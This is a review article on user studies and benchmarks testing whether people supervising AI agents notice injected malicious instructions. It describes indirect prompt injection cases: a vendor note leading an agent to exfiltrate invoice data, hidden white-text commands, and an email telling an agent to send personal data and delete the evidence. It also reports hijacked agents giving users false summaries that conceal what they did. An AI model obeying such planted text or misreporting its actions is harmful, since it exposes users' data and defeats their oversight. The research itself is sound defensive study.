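# Can people supervising AI agents notice injected malicious instructions? Evidence from user studies

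## What an injected instruction is and where a person could notice it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a terminal. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants text that gets the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. The planted text is called the injected instruction. The attack is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads for its task, such as an email, a web page or a file. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect form agent hijacking.

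Developers defend against prompt injection with training, filters and limits on what an agent may do, and many also rely on the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a guide for the public, describes an agent that asks for confirmation before a purchase and a "Watch Mode" that pauses work on a sensitive site when the user leaves the tab. OpenAI also advises users to check carefully that a proposed action looks right, and compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. These safeguards and this advice assume that a user who looks will see something wrong. Whether that is true depends on where the attack becomes visible, and study results also depend on what researchers count as noticing.

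### Why an agent takes a stranger's text for an order

An agent works in a loop. It reads the user's request and the material gathered so far, chooses a step, calls a tool to carry it out, and reads the tool's output before choosing the next one. The request and the tool output both enter the model's input as text. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to the trouble language models have telling instructions from data within their input.

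In one training example, Julien writes a letter asking John to post an application and to make a payment by the end of the week. He also adds a line telling an email assistant to summarise all the bank statements in the inbox and send them to an outside address. John gets requests by email every day and can tell which of them concern him. An agent reading the letter for him receives three requests, and nothing in the format marks any of them as coming from its user.

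### Where a person could catch it: an invoice task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of where a person might catch such an attack. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Midway through, the agent opens a vendor's note that contains an injected instruction. The agent follows the instruction and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

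A user who opened the source text, here the vendor's note, might notice a sentence that doesn't belong there. But people give this kind of job to an agent to avoid reading the notes, and in normal use they will probably open this one only if something else has already looked wrong.

Another chance comes while the agent works. Its log records that it selected raw rows and wrote a file. Before the transfer, the user sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny the action. The prompt alone does not reveal the problem in this case, because the user permits the tool, the recipient is the right auditor, and the file name, report.csv, is unremarkable. To notice the problem, the user has to connect the attachment with the rows that went into it and the restriction they set at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They contrast it with a local violation, such as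 a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which a reviewer can see in the request itself.

To catch a cumulative violation, the user would have to read the log as well. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a report on a large public attack competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume, without testing it, that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Some confirmation prompts show more evidence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for cases where an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The product then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A prompt that displayed the raw rows would at least show the invoice user the evidence.

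The last place a person could notice an injection is the result. Opening the file after the transfer would show what happened, but too late to prevent it. Most users look instead at the agent's closing message, which is weaker evidence because the agent writes it with the injected text still in its input. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In another, the agent posts a one-star review and tells the user that the five-star review they asked for is up. Habit may also make users less likely to notice, since people monitor a system less once it has been working well (automation complacency) and follow its output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias).

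### Hidden text and text that looks ordinary

Some injected instructions are invisible to a person reading the page that contains them. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports an eleven-day trial on a live personal website whose pages carried instructions in tiny white text. Visitors could not see the words, but any program that fetched the page received them in the source code. Of 48 requests from outside, 11 contained part of the response that the text called for, and none contained all of it. The trial ended because an unknown third party, who had presumably looked at the code, reported the text to the hosting provider.

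Attackers also hide instructions with invisible characters and page styling, but hiding an instruction does not seem to make a model more likely to follow it. In the competition data, attempts that encoded or obscured their text succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as attempts that buried the instruction in legitimate-looking content. The comparison is rough because the average attempt fell under four such categories, but it suggests that attackers lose little by leaving the text visible and making it look routine.

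OpenAI gives an example of an ordinary-looking injected instruction, in an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opens with good wishes for the week and mentions restructuring materials from last Thursday's meeting. It then lists action items, including role descriptions to finalise, a budget question for the finance team, and an employee's name and address to look up. It mentions the recipient's "assistant tool" only after this list, with the claim that the tool has full authorisation to submit the employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails.

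OpenAI argues that catching a message like this with an automated filter is as hard as catching a lie, often without the necessary context. The recipient has some of that context because she knows whether there was a meeting on Thursday, but she may not use it while skimming a summary of her inbox.

Results for filters are a poor guide to what people would notice, because text that gets past a filter can look absurd to a person. Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to beat software that deletes instructions to AI systems from incoming text. One email that succeeded had a subject line in capitals and words broken up with hyphens and full stops ("inst-ruction", "wa.nt"). Most people would probably notice something odd about it.

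### The same sentence, legitimate or malicious

A reader who spots an instruction to an AI system still has to decide whether it is malicious, and the wording may not be enough to tell. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version adds that "an automated reply from your email assistant confirming receipt of this version is fine". The other cites a company framework under which the assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails".

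They then paired each email with two requests from the user. If the user has asked only for a summary of pending legal emails, the agent should send nothing, whichever version arrives, but if the user has asked it to reply and confirm receipt, sending is correct for both. Whether sending is legitimate therefore depends on what the user authorised, which the email alone doesn't show. Two commercial-style injection filters, which saw only the emails, could not distinguish the authority-claiming version from the neutral one. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

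The agents did badly too. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, correctly sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised one. But when the user had asked only for a summary, it still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the claim of authority and 49.8% without it. Because an agent can exceed its instructions even without a false claim of authority, a supervisor who sees an unauthorised reply has seen overreach (an agent action outside what the user asked for, whatever its cause) but cannot yet conclude that there was an attack.

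Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw a general argument from cases like these. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores this statement is useless if it is true, but an agent that acts on it has fallen for an attack if it is false. A rule strict enough to stop every such attack will block some honest requests, and a looser rule will let some attacks through. The argument is informal and concerns software. A supervising user has one advantage over the software, because she knows what she asked for, but she may still have to call the department head to find out whether the refund was approved.

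### What counts as noticing

In user studies, noticing means reporting that something was unusual, without having to say what, while identification means correctly describing the attack. For example, an invoice user who says the export looked odd has noticed something, but one who explains that the vendor's note led the agent to attach raw rows has identified the attack. This difference matters because a person who only notices something odd may assume it was a bug and carry on.

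Studies in which participants allow or deny actions usually measure the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that participants approve. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a person rejects a harmless action or text or reports it as suspicious.

A detection rate by itself cannot separate a perceptive reviewer from a jumpy one. Suppose there are 100 vendor notes and ten of them carry an injected instruction. One reader flags nine of the ten, along with 81 of the 90 harmless notes. Her detection rate is 90%, but so is her false alarm rate, and she would have done as well by flagging nine notes in every ten unread. Her colleague flags six of the ten and four of the harmless notes, a false alarm rate of about 4%. He misses more attacks, yet only he shows any ability to tell the notes apart. (Signal detection theory turns such a pair of rates into a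 single figure for sensitivity.)

Unsafe approval rates can mislead in the same way. A reviewer who denies everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero, so Hossain and colleagues also report how many harmless requests their participants approved. Das and colleagues found this problem in software when they tested a detector that blocks the agent whenever it flags something. They used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 34.67% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 69.07% to 7.22%.

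Self-reports also need a comparison group whose agent nobody attacked. When a researcher asks after a session whether anything seemed unusual, some people will mention a slow page or a strange phrase even if there was no attack.

### What attack tests measure

Most published figures on prompt injection measure what the agent does, not whether a person would notice the attack. *VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on replicas of five platforms, including Amazon, BBC News and an email client, with the malicious prompts in plain view on the screen. The paper says that such attacks are typically easy for humans to detect, but it did not test this with participants, and it could only hold for someone looking at the screen at the right moment. The paper explicitly assumes a user who delegates the task and does not supervise it any further. It measures how often the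 agent attempts the malicious task and how often it completes it. On some platforms, agents fell for the attack in up to 51% of cases if they controlled a whole computer, and in up to 100% if they worked only in a browser.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues report required attackers to conceal the attack from the user in most scenarios. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met a set of criteria, which always included concealment. Two scenarios scored only the reply, and the other seven scored only the action, so those seven did not test concealment. A language model scored the replies; no human users judged whether they would have been fooled. In one scenario, where the attacker plants a command in a project file, a reply failed if it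 questioned the command and passed if the agent ran it with no sign of concern. None of the eight earlier benchmarks that the paper lists for comparison required concealment.

The competition also gives a hint of how often agents reveal an attack in their replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. These second percentages appear to be shares of the attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, because 16% times 53% gives the overall success rate of 8.5% that the paper reports for Gemini. Many hijacked agents therefore wrote replies that failed the check, and some of those replies may have mentioned the planted text. The number that did is uncertain because some scenarios had further criteria and participants saw the replies before choosing which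 attempts to submit.

*CommandSans* reports "stealth", the percentage of attacks that the user could not detect, but no users took part, and the paper does not explain how anyone judged what a user could detect. The figures come from the exercise with expert attackers, who each placed one email in the inbox of an agent whose user wanted a summary of messages about the bank UBS. Each attacker tried to get the agent to forward that summary to an outsider or to send a message of the attacker's choosing. Stealth was 31.15% with no defence, 20% with the paper's filter and 50% with an improved version of the filter. These percentages fit 38 of 122 successful attacks, 2 of 10 and 3 of 6, so the two figures for the defended agent provide almost no evidence.

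How often injected instructions succeed varies greatly with the test. Success rates in the competition ran from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attackers could see the whole conversation, which they rarely could in practice. The organiser, Gray Swan, has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For newer models, the figures come mainly from the developers themselves. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes tests by Anthropic in which attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against its own Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on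 average in OpenAI's tests.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, also reports that greater capability alone does not make an agent robust and that agents rarely refuse injected instructions explicitly. If an agent ignores an injected instruction without saying so, its user does not learn of the attack. Training against prompt injection may make this more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told two models to summarise 4,300 emails containing injected instructions and to flag anything suspicious. The ordinary LLaMA model flagged 89.8% of the emails, while Meta SecAlign, a version of LLaMA with extra training against injection, flagged 54.6%. Neither model sent any of the emails that the attackers wanted.

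## Reading the text that carries the instruction: README files and website fine print

In the invoice task, the user's first chance to catch the attack was to open the vendor's note and read it. Two studies show how people handle such text. In one, participants reviewed README files, which explain what a software project does and how to install it. In the other, participants filled in web forms, and a long privacy policy popped up on some pages. No participant in either study supervised a running agent. The README participants edited documents, and the web participants did by hand the tasks that an agent would otherwise do.

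### Fifteen readers and 45 reviews

README files contain instructions for installing software, such as running commands, downloading files and changing settings, which makes them a good place to plant a malicious instruction. The README study, which appeared in March 2026, used 500 README files from public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An annotator added an instruction to each file's setup or requirements section, typically one to send a private file to an outside server, and two other annotators checked that it looked plausible there.

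Each injected instruction asked for a system command that copies a file to another machine, an upload through an application, or an email. The instructions were phrased as direct orders, suggestions, requests in the voice of a team, or claims that the step was the default. They appeared either in the README itself or on a page up to five links away. Anthropic's computer-use agent, then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sent out the private data in up to 85% of trials, and direct orders worked best.

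For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 at a European university. Most were graduate students. Six were in computer science, four in electrical engineering, three in management information systems and two in robotics, and all had used README files before. Each participant reviewed three randomly chosen files and filled in a questionnaire for every file. The task was to find sentences "that may require clarification, revision, or removal" to make the README clearer or more complete. The task description did not mention security.

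Nobody identified an injected instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 questionnaires, participants reported nothing abnormal. In another 18, they mentioned only grammar or unnatural phrasing, and in the remaining three they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous but did not locate the injection. Participants asked for more pictures, a citation, download links for the datasets and a shorter "About" paragraph. One found it odd that a README invited readers to say hi or discuss a partnership at a company email address, though this looks like an ordinary contact line.

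Nobody therefore identified the injected instruction, but how often people noticed something odd is less certain. The researchers used a separate category for comments that called a sentence unclear or unnatural without mentioning security. The sample comments in it concern matters such as an unexplained temperature parameter, and nearly the same comment appears among the samples for detected attacks, so the coding was loose. The rate of noticing could be anywhere from zero, if the injected text prompted none of the 21 comments about odd phrasing or vague danger, to 47% of reviews, if it prompted all of them. The researchers also do not report how many of the reviewed files kept the instruction behind a link, where a person reading only the README would not have seen it.

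### How much 0 out of 15 can show

Even if 10% of readers like these would flag an injected instruction in at least one of three files, a study of 15 readers would find no detections about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21).

With zero detections out of 15, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of zero to about 22%. The upper end is the detection rate *p* at which there would be a 2.5% chance of zero detections. Solving (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.025 gives *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/15), or about 0.22.

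Using 45 instead of 15 in the formula would lower the upper end to about 8%, but that calculation assumes 45 independent reviews, and each person reviewed three files. Someone who treats the first file as a copy-editing job will probably treat the other two the same way, so the 30 extra reviews provide less information than 30 new readers would have.

Even at 22%, nearly four in five readers would miss the attack, which is a problem for a product that relies on them to notice it. But the interval only accounts for chance variation in sampling similar students at one university. Security engineers might do much better, and the researchers want a larger sample that includes them and professional developers.

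### Asking about clarity or about security

The researchers deliberately left security out of the task. Participants who know what researchers are looking for tend to supply it, and someone told to look for attacks will read differently from someone who just wants to install software. The 303-person experiment in *Are You Sure?* (2026) avoids abstract security puzzles for the same reason.

Because of this choice, the README study measures whether people notice the instructions unprompted and provides almost no evidence about whether they could find them if asked to look. Participants reviewing for clarity had no reason to correct a clearly written instruction to upload a file. Someone who did find the instruction strange might have assumed that the project had a reason for it, and not mentioned it because nobody had asked. The researchers conclude that people cannot detect these instructions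 "under naturalistic review conditions", and they list a review with an explicit security task as future work.

Experiments on code review suggest that what reviewers are asked to look for strongly affects what they notice. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java with two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and the other relied on MD5, a hash function long known to be insecure. Of the 33 developers given no special instruction, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Of the 41 who were told that the researchers were interested in security, 19 (46%) found the first and 25 (61%) found the second. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve these results. When the uninstructed developers were asked why they had missed the log flaw, they most often answered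 that they had been focusing on something other than security. One had been looking at structure and readability, much like the README participants.

Warning reviewers that a flaw exists helps them find some kinds more than others. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 developers each reviewed code containing one flaw, and 80 missed it. The researchers then told these 80 that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Of the 28 whose code was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack, 13 now found the flaw, compared with only 7 of the 52 whose code failed to check a quantity. No group looked again without a warning, so some of the gain may come from the second reading. For most people, an injected instruction in a README is probably closer to the unchecked quantity, since few have ever seen one.

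Both experiments concern flaws in code, so their percentages do not apply to injected instructions. But they give reason to doubt that the README result is the limit of what people can find. A README experiment with a security task might well produce a detection rate far above 22%.

It might also produce many more false alarms. *Creative Persuasion*, a study in which 340 people handled emails for a fictional office manager, cites earlier work showing that participants who know an experiment is about phishing raise more false alarms. Its own participants were therefore told only that the study was about how people manage email. A security version of the README study would also need clean files to measure false alarms.

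It is also unclear how well a reminder works in ordinary life, where it comes hours or days before the attack and people are busy with other work. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a health care trial, 44% of people who received a brief priming message clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 65% of the control group. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

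### Software given the same kind of file

The README study also tested 12 scanners from the LLM Guard package and six language models as detectors. Eight of the scanners caught none of the injected instructions. The table shows the share of files that each of the other four scanners and each model flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | Clean README (false alarms) | Instruction in the README | Instruction behind a link |
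|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (scanner) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (scanner) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (scanner) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection (scanner) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners with high detection rates flagged nearly everything. BanSubstrings, for instance, flagged the words "test", "hello", "world", "private" and "secret", which are common in legitimate setup notes. The scanner built for prompt injection flagged clean and injected files equally often, so its results did not help tell them apart.

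GPT-4o and o3 did much better, flagging 90% of the files with the instruction in the text and none of the clean ones. The researchers still conclude that no detector was reliable, mainly because the models missed most instructions behind links. The sample may also have been very small. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so there could have been as few as ten files of each kind. By the calculation used above, zero false alarms in ten files is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

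The researchers asked the models directly whether each README was safe, but they never asked the participants. The gap between GPT-4o's 90% and the participants' zero could therefore reflect this difference in questioning as well as any difference in how well models and people read.

False alarms are also a bigger problem outside a test set, because real attacks are rare and people often write about them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search of one month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of injected instructions. After the researchers removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Among the false positives, 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly", and 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack. A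 human reviewer given this list would have to dismiss more than 16 harmless items for every real one.

### Fine print and extra fields on web forms

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, first published in April 2025) compared people with agents that operate a browser through screenshots and clicks. The experiment used 39 everyday tasks on 19 real websites, such as checking a trip on an airline's site, and six manipulated versions of each page. All 234 resulting pages were manipulated.

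The attack closest to an injected instruction is called fine-print injection. A lengthy privacy policy popped up before the task was complete. One clause, visible to anyone who read that far, contained an instruction to visit a malicious website and provide personal information, and the surrounding text justified this with phrases such as "for identity verification". Two other attacks also sought personal data. One added a field to the form, such as a credit score field below the booking code on an airline page. The other added a link to a phishing page, with text encouraging people to use it. The remaining three attacks were a preselected paid membership, an emotional appeal to join a paid membership, and a link that froze the page.

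The researchers recruited 39 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant did six tasks, one with each type of attack, and no two people saw the same page. They played a fictional character, John Davis, and had access to his address, income, insurance number and other details. The researchers told them to protect this information as they would their own, but did not specify which details each task required. A script recorded what participants typed and clicked, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the log showed the harmful outcome.

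| Attack | What counted as success | People | Six agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-print injection | People: accepted the policy, then entered unsuitable private data. Agents: carried out the planted command | 90% | 18–74% |
| Extra form field | Entered the unsuitable data | 74% | 8–77% |
| Phishing link | Followed the link and entered private data | 38% | 0–38% |
| Membership switched on | Left it on | 77% | 74–100% |
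| Appeal to join | Switched the membership on | 69% | 0–3% |
| Freezing link | Clicked it more than twice | 10% | 0–18% |

Across all six attacks, people fell for 140 of the 234 pages, or 60%. They completed every task, but this is weak evidence of their judgement because they had to finish each task and upload its log before starting the next. Two coders scored the logs and agreed almost perfectly (0.996 for completion and 0.962 for attack success, where 1 is full agreement).

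On the fine-print pages, 38 of the 39 participants accepted the policy, and 35 (the 90% in the table) also entered private data that the task did not call for. That rate is high for people who had just read that they should protect the data, but most people accept privacy policies unread on any website. The log does not show whether participants missed the clause or saw it and went along. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to inattention, trust or the habit of ignoring legal text, and acknowledge that they could not confirm how attentive participants were.

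The same problem affects the other figures. A participant might have thought the credit-score field strange but filled it in anyway, since the money and the identity were imaginary and the study paid three dollars for finishing. The 24 people who avoided the phishing link may have recognised it or may have had no reason to click. The figures measure compliance, and nobody asked participants what they had noticed. The study also had no clean pages, so it provides no false alarm rate and doesn't show how much unnecessary information people would have typed into an honest form.

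One of the human figures is also in doubt. The paper's table and the later poster both give 76.9% for the preselected membership, but the claim in the paper's discussion that people resist such defaults better than agents relies on a figure of 35.9%. If the table is right, people did slightly worse than the most cautious agent and only somewhat better than the rest.

Before and after each task, participants rated how willing they would be to let an AI agent do it for them. The ratings did not change significantly for any attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that the pages contained attacks. That is possible, but participants had also not seen an agent do anything, so they had little reason to change their minds. For the same reason, the experiment does not support the paper's description of the 38 acceptances as overtrust in agent outputs. *Dark Patterns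 Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, did examine people overseeing an agent.

### How the agents did on those pages

The six agents also had instructions to protect privacy. On the fine-print pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the planted command in 74% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 72%, GPT-4o in 67%, LLaMA-3.3-70B in 59%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 41% and OpenAI's Operator in 18%. The rate for people was higher, at 90%, but the criterion for counting them was looser. An agent had to act on the clause, for example by opening the phishing page and entering data there, while a person only had to accept the policy and then enter unsuitable data when prompted.

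All of these models date from May 2024 to March 2025, so the percentages are out of date. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 found a far lower rate, though with different attacks. Manipulated screens can still mislead newer agents. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked in the wrong place after the researchers added decoy icons to a screenshot of a Windows program. That attack distracts the agent without using a written command, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would obey an instruction in a privacy policy.

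Operator's result is the most relevant to human oversight. It fell for few of the attacks, partly because it stopped or turned to the user when it met something risky. It completed only 49% of the fine-print tasks, compared with 74% to 97% for the other agents. Stopping prevents harm only if the user then makes a better decision than the agent would have. People working through these pages on their own mostly did not decide better, but a user whose agent has just stopped at a privacy policy at least has a reason to read it.

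## The 303-person experiment with compromised agents: who noticed

Unlike the README readers and the people filling in web forms, the 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* had agents working for them. These agents were compromised and acted on injected instructions or on tampered memory or tools. Participants carried out office and personal tasks, and the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%.

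Both figures need careful interpretation because every agent in the experiment was compromised, some attacks left almost no visible sign, and several of the paper's numbers conflict with each other.

### Three tasks per person

The researchers recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific and paid them €9 an hour. They started with 329 participants and removed nine who finished the 40-minute study in under 20 minutes, seven who did not follow the instructions, and ten who gave nonsensical or copied answers. Of the 303 participants who remained, 70% were aged 18 to 34, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Just over half used AI tools every day.

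In a survey before the tasks, 97.0% of participants reported at least moderate trust in AI systems to do tasks accurately, 75.9% said they often checked the output, and about three quarters felt sure they could spot problems.

The researchers built a test platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with nine scenarios in three fixed sets. Each participant worked through one set. In each scenario, they had a role, a goal, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and realistic material such as an inbox, a folder of CVs or a codebase. A short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task as they normally would. The paper describes the assignment of sets as random, but according to an appendix, the set with the medical task and the two programming tasks went to people with a relevant background.

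Participants also saw different warnings. One group got only the opening disclaimer, another had a reminder beside every reply, and a third got alerts that interrupted them. People who got reminders or alerts were more likely to notice the attack. Only 24% of users noticed the disclaimer, so the disclaimer-only group roughly shows how often people notice an attack without a warning.

### A German word in a cover letter

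In one scenario, participants asked an agent to write cover letters for job advertisements. The web page of one advertisement contained an instruction in white type to spell "University" as "Universität". As with the white text in the personal-website trial, people could not see the instruction, but the agent could read it and used the German spelling in the letter. The researchers designed the instruction as a watermark for AI-written text, so an employer could use the same method to find applicants who had not written their own letters.

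The participant therefore received a normal English letter with one German word in it. They could see the word only by reading that letter, which was one of several the agent had written.

In a questionnaire, the researchers then asked participants how many letters they had reviewed in detail, how well the letters matched their expectations, what they had relied on in judging them, how much they had trusted them and how stressed they had felt. The researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the letters only after these questions. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and those who answered yes or unsure described what they had seen. The researchers counted both answers as noticing.

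Identifying the attack was difficult in this scenario, because the participant had to infer an invisible line of text on a web page from one foreign word. The researchers do not explain who judged the participants' descriptions or how strictly.

### 8.6% of tasks, not of people

The abstract says that 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, but this figure is almost certainly the share of tasks in which someone noticed something. The results tables list 183 people in the group that saw only the disclaimer, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6% (15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%). Those 183 people did three tasks each, for a total of 549, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The rates for the other groups and for the subgroups also fit whole numbers of tasks.

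The share of people who noticed at least one attack is therefore higher. The 47 cases could have come from as few as 16 people (9% of the group), if each noticed something in all three tasks, or from as many as 47 (26%). Across all three warning groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once, in what works out to 128 tasks, or about 1.5 each. If the same average held in the disclaimer group, about 31 people (17%) noticed something at least once.

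The lower figure matters more for a product that relies on its user to stop an attack, because it is the chance that a user notices any particular attack. Participants could explain the attack in 15 of the 549 tasks (the 2.7% identification rate), which is about a third of the cases where they noticed something.

### What each attack left to see

The researchers classify five of the nine scenarios as indirect prompt injection, three as attacks on the agent's memory and one as an attack on a tool. The last column of this table lists the evidence a participant could in principle have found.

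| Agent's task | What misled the agent | What a participant could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Invisible line in an advertisement | German spelling in one letter |
| Choose the best candidate | Invisible layer in one CV, praising the applicant | Claims that the visible CV does not support |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Hidden instruction that changed the score | A score that does not match the patient's answers |
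| Assess a candidate's code | Instruction in the code's comments | The comment itself, or an assessment that does not fit the code |
| Answer a question with web sources | Top search result telling the agent to switch off its search tool and invent citations | Citations that do not check out |
| Recommend a software package | False guide in the agent's knowledge base | A malicious package with a plausible name, "deepseek-ai" |
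| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Health details left over from the first booking | Heart surgery mentioned in the flight's special requirements |
| Answer emails | Email telling the agent to send out personal data and delete the evidence | Little or nothing after the agent had finished |
| Compare transport options | Tool description that added $10 to a competitor's fare | A fare higher than the competitor's real one |

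The boundaries between these classes are loose. The researchers count the email scenario as a memory attack, but by the usual definition it is an indirect prompt injection, because the agent obeys instructions in a message it reads for its task. The tool description could also be counted as one. The flight booking scenario involves no attacker. The agent fails to keep two tasks separate, so this scenario is better evidence of whether people notice ordinary agent errors.

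In the cover letter and flight booking scenarios, the agent's output contained evidence of the attack. Most of the other outputs looked normal, so participants had to compare them with something else, for example by adding up the questionnaire or looking up the package. To check the fare, they would have needed a price from a source other than the agent, and the paper does not say whether they could get one. In the email scenario, the agent deleted both the malicious message and its own reply, so a participant who reported nothing may not have been careless.

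Noticing rates did not rise with the visibility of the evidence. With only the disclaimer, participants noticed something in 6.3% of cover-letter tasks, 7.9% of transport tasks, 9.3% of email tasks and 9.8% of web-search tasks. About 60 people did each of these, so each rate depends on four to six people and the differences could easily be chance. Still, it is odd that participants reported an attack designed to erase its own traces at least as often as a misspelt word on the page. Some may have watched the agent delete the messages, and others may have been reporting something unrelated to the attack.

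### No honest agent for comparison

There is no way to tell these explanations apart, because no participant used an uncompromised agent. The researchers ran their agents without attacks only to check that six language models gave similar answers under normal conditions. Before the study, they ran every attack ten times on each model. The attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 98.9% of the time, or in 89 of 90 runs. Almost every participant should therefore have faced a working attack in every task, although the paper does not report the success rate with real participants typing the requests.

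The experiment included no honest agents, so its false alarm rate is unknown. False alarms could make up much of the 8.6%, since that figure includes people who answered "unsure". If 6% of people using an honest agent would also have answered "yes" or "unsure", the attacks would account for only 2.6 of the 8.6 percentage points. The identification rate is more reliable, since few people would correctly describe a hidden instruction by luck.

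Other studies of manipulated AI systems have included a comparison with an unmanipulated one. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of trust in a cybersecurity chatbot, every participant did three tasks with an honest model and then two with a model trained to give bad advice. The bad model always came last, so tiredness or growing familiarity could have affected the result, but each participant's tasks with the honest model did provide a baseline. *The Illusion of Choice* compared decisions that people made with neutral and manipulated versions of a system that looks up documents before it answers. Manipulation reduced their accuracy by up to 50 percentage points.

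The questionnaire may also have raised the noticing rate by giving the attack away. In the last question on the cover-letter form, participants learn that one letter contained manipulated content because of an invisible element on the web page, and answer how severe they consider this kind of problem. If all the questions were on one screen, participants could have read this before answering whether they had noticed anything. If every form ended this way, participants also knew about the attacks before filling in their second form. Noticing rates for first tasks alone would avoid this carryover between forms, but the paper does not include them.

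The true rate of unprompted noticing could be below 8.6%, given the missing baseline and the revealing form. However, the attacks were difficult to notice, and people might do better against attacks that leave clearer evidence.

### Technical professionals and everyone else

The researchers report that people with technical expertise noticed less than others, and call this the "Expert's Paradox". They attribute this to experts using their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output while assuming the agent produced it honestly. For example, a programmer reviewing an agent's suggestion might check that the code works without asking why the agent chose a particular package.

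This could well happen, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. With only the disclaimer, the 69 technical professionals noticed something in 14 of their 207 tasks (6.8%), and the 114 other participants did in 33 of 342 (9.6%). If the professionals had noticed at the same rate as everyone else, they would have reported about 20 cases. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time if expertise made no difference. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test treats three tasks by the same person as independent.

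Professionals also noticed less often than everyone else in the two groups with stronger warnings. Across all three groups, professionals noticed in 44 of 357 tasks (12.3%), compared with 84 of 552 (15.2%) for everyone else (p-value of about 0.22).

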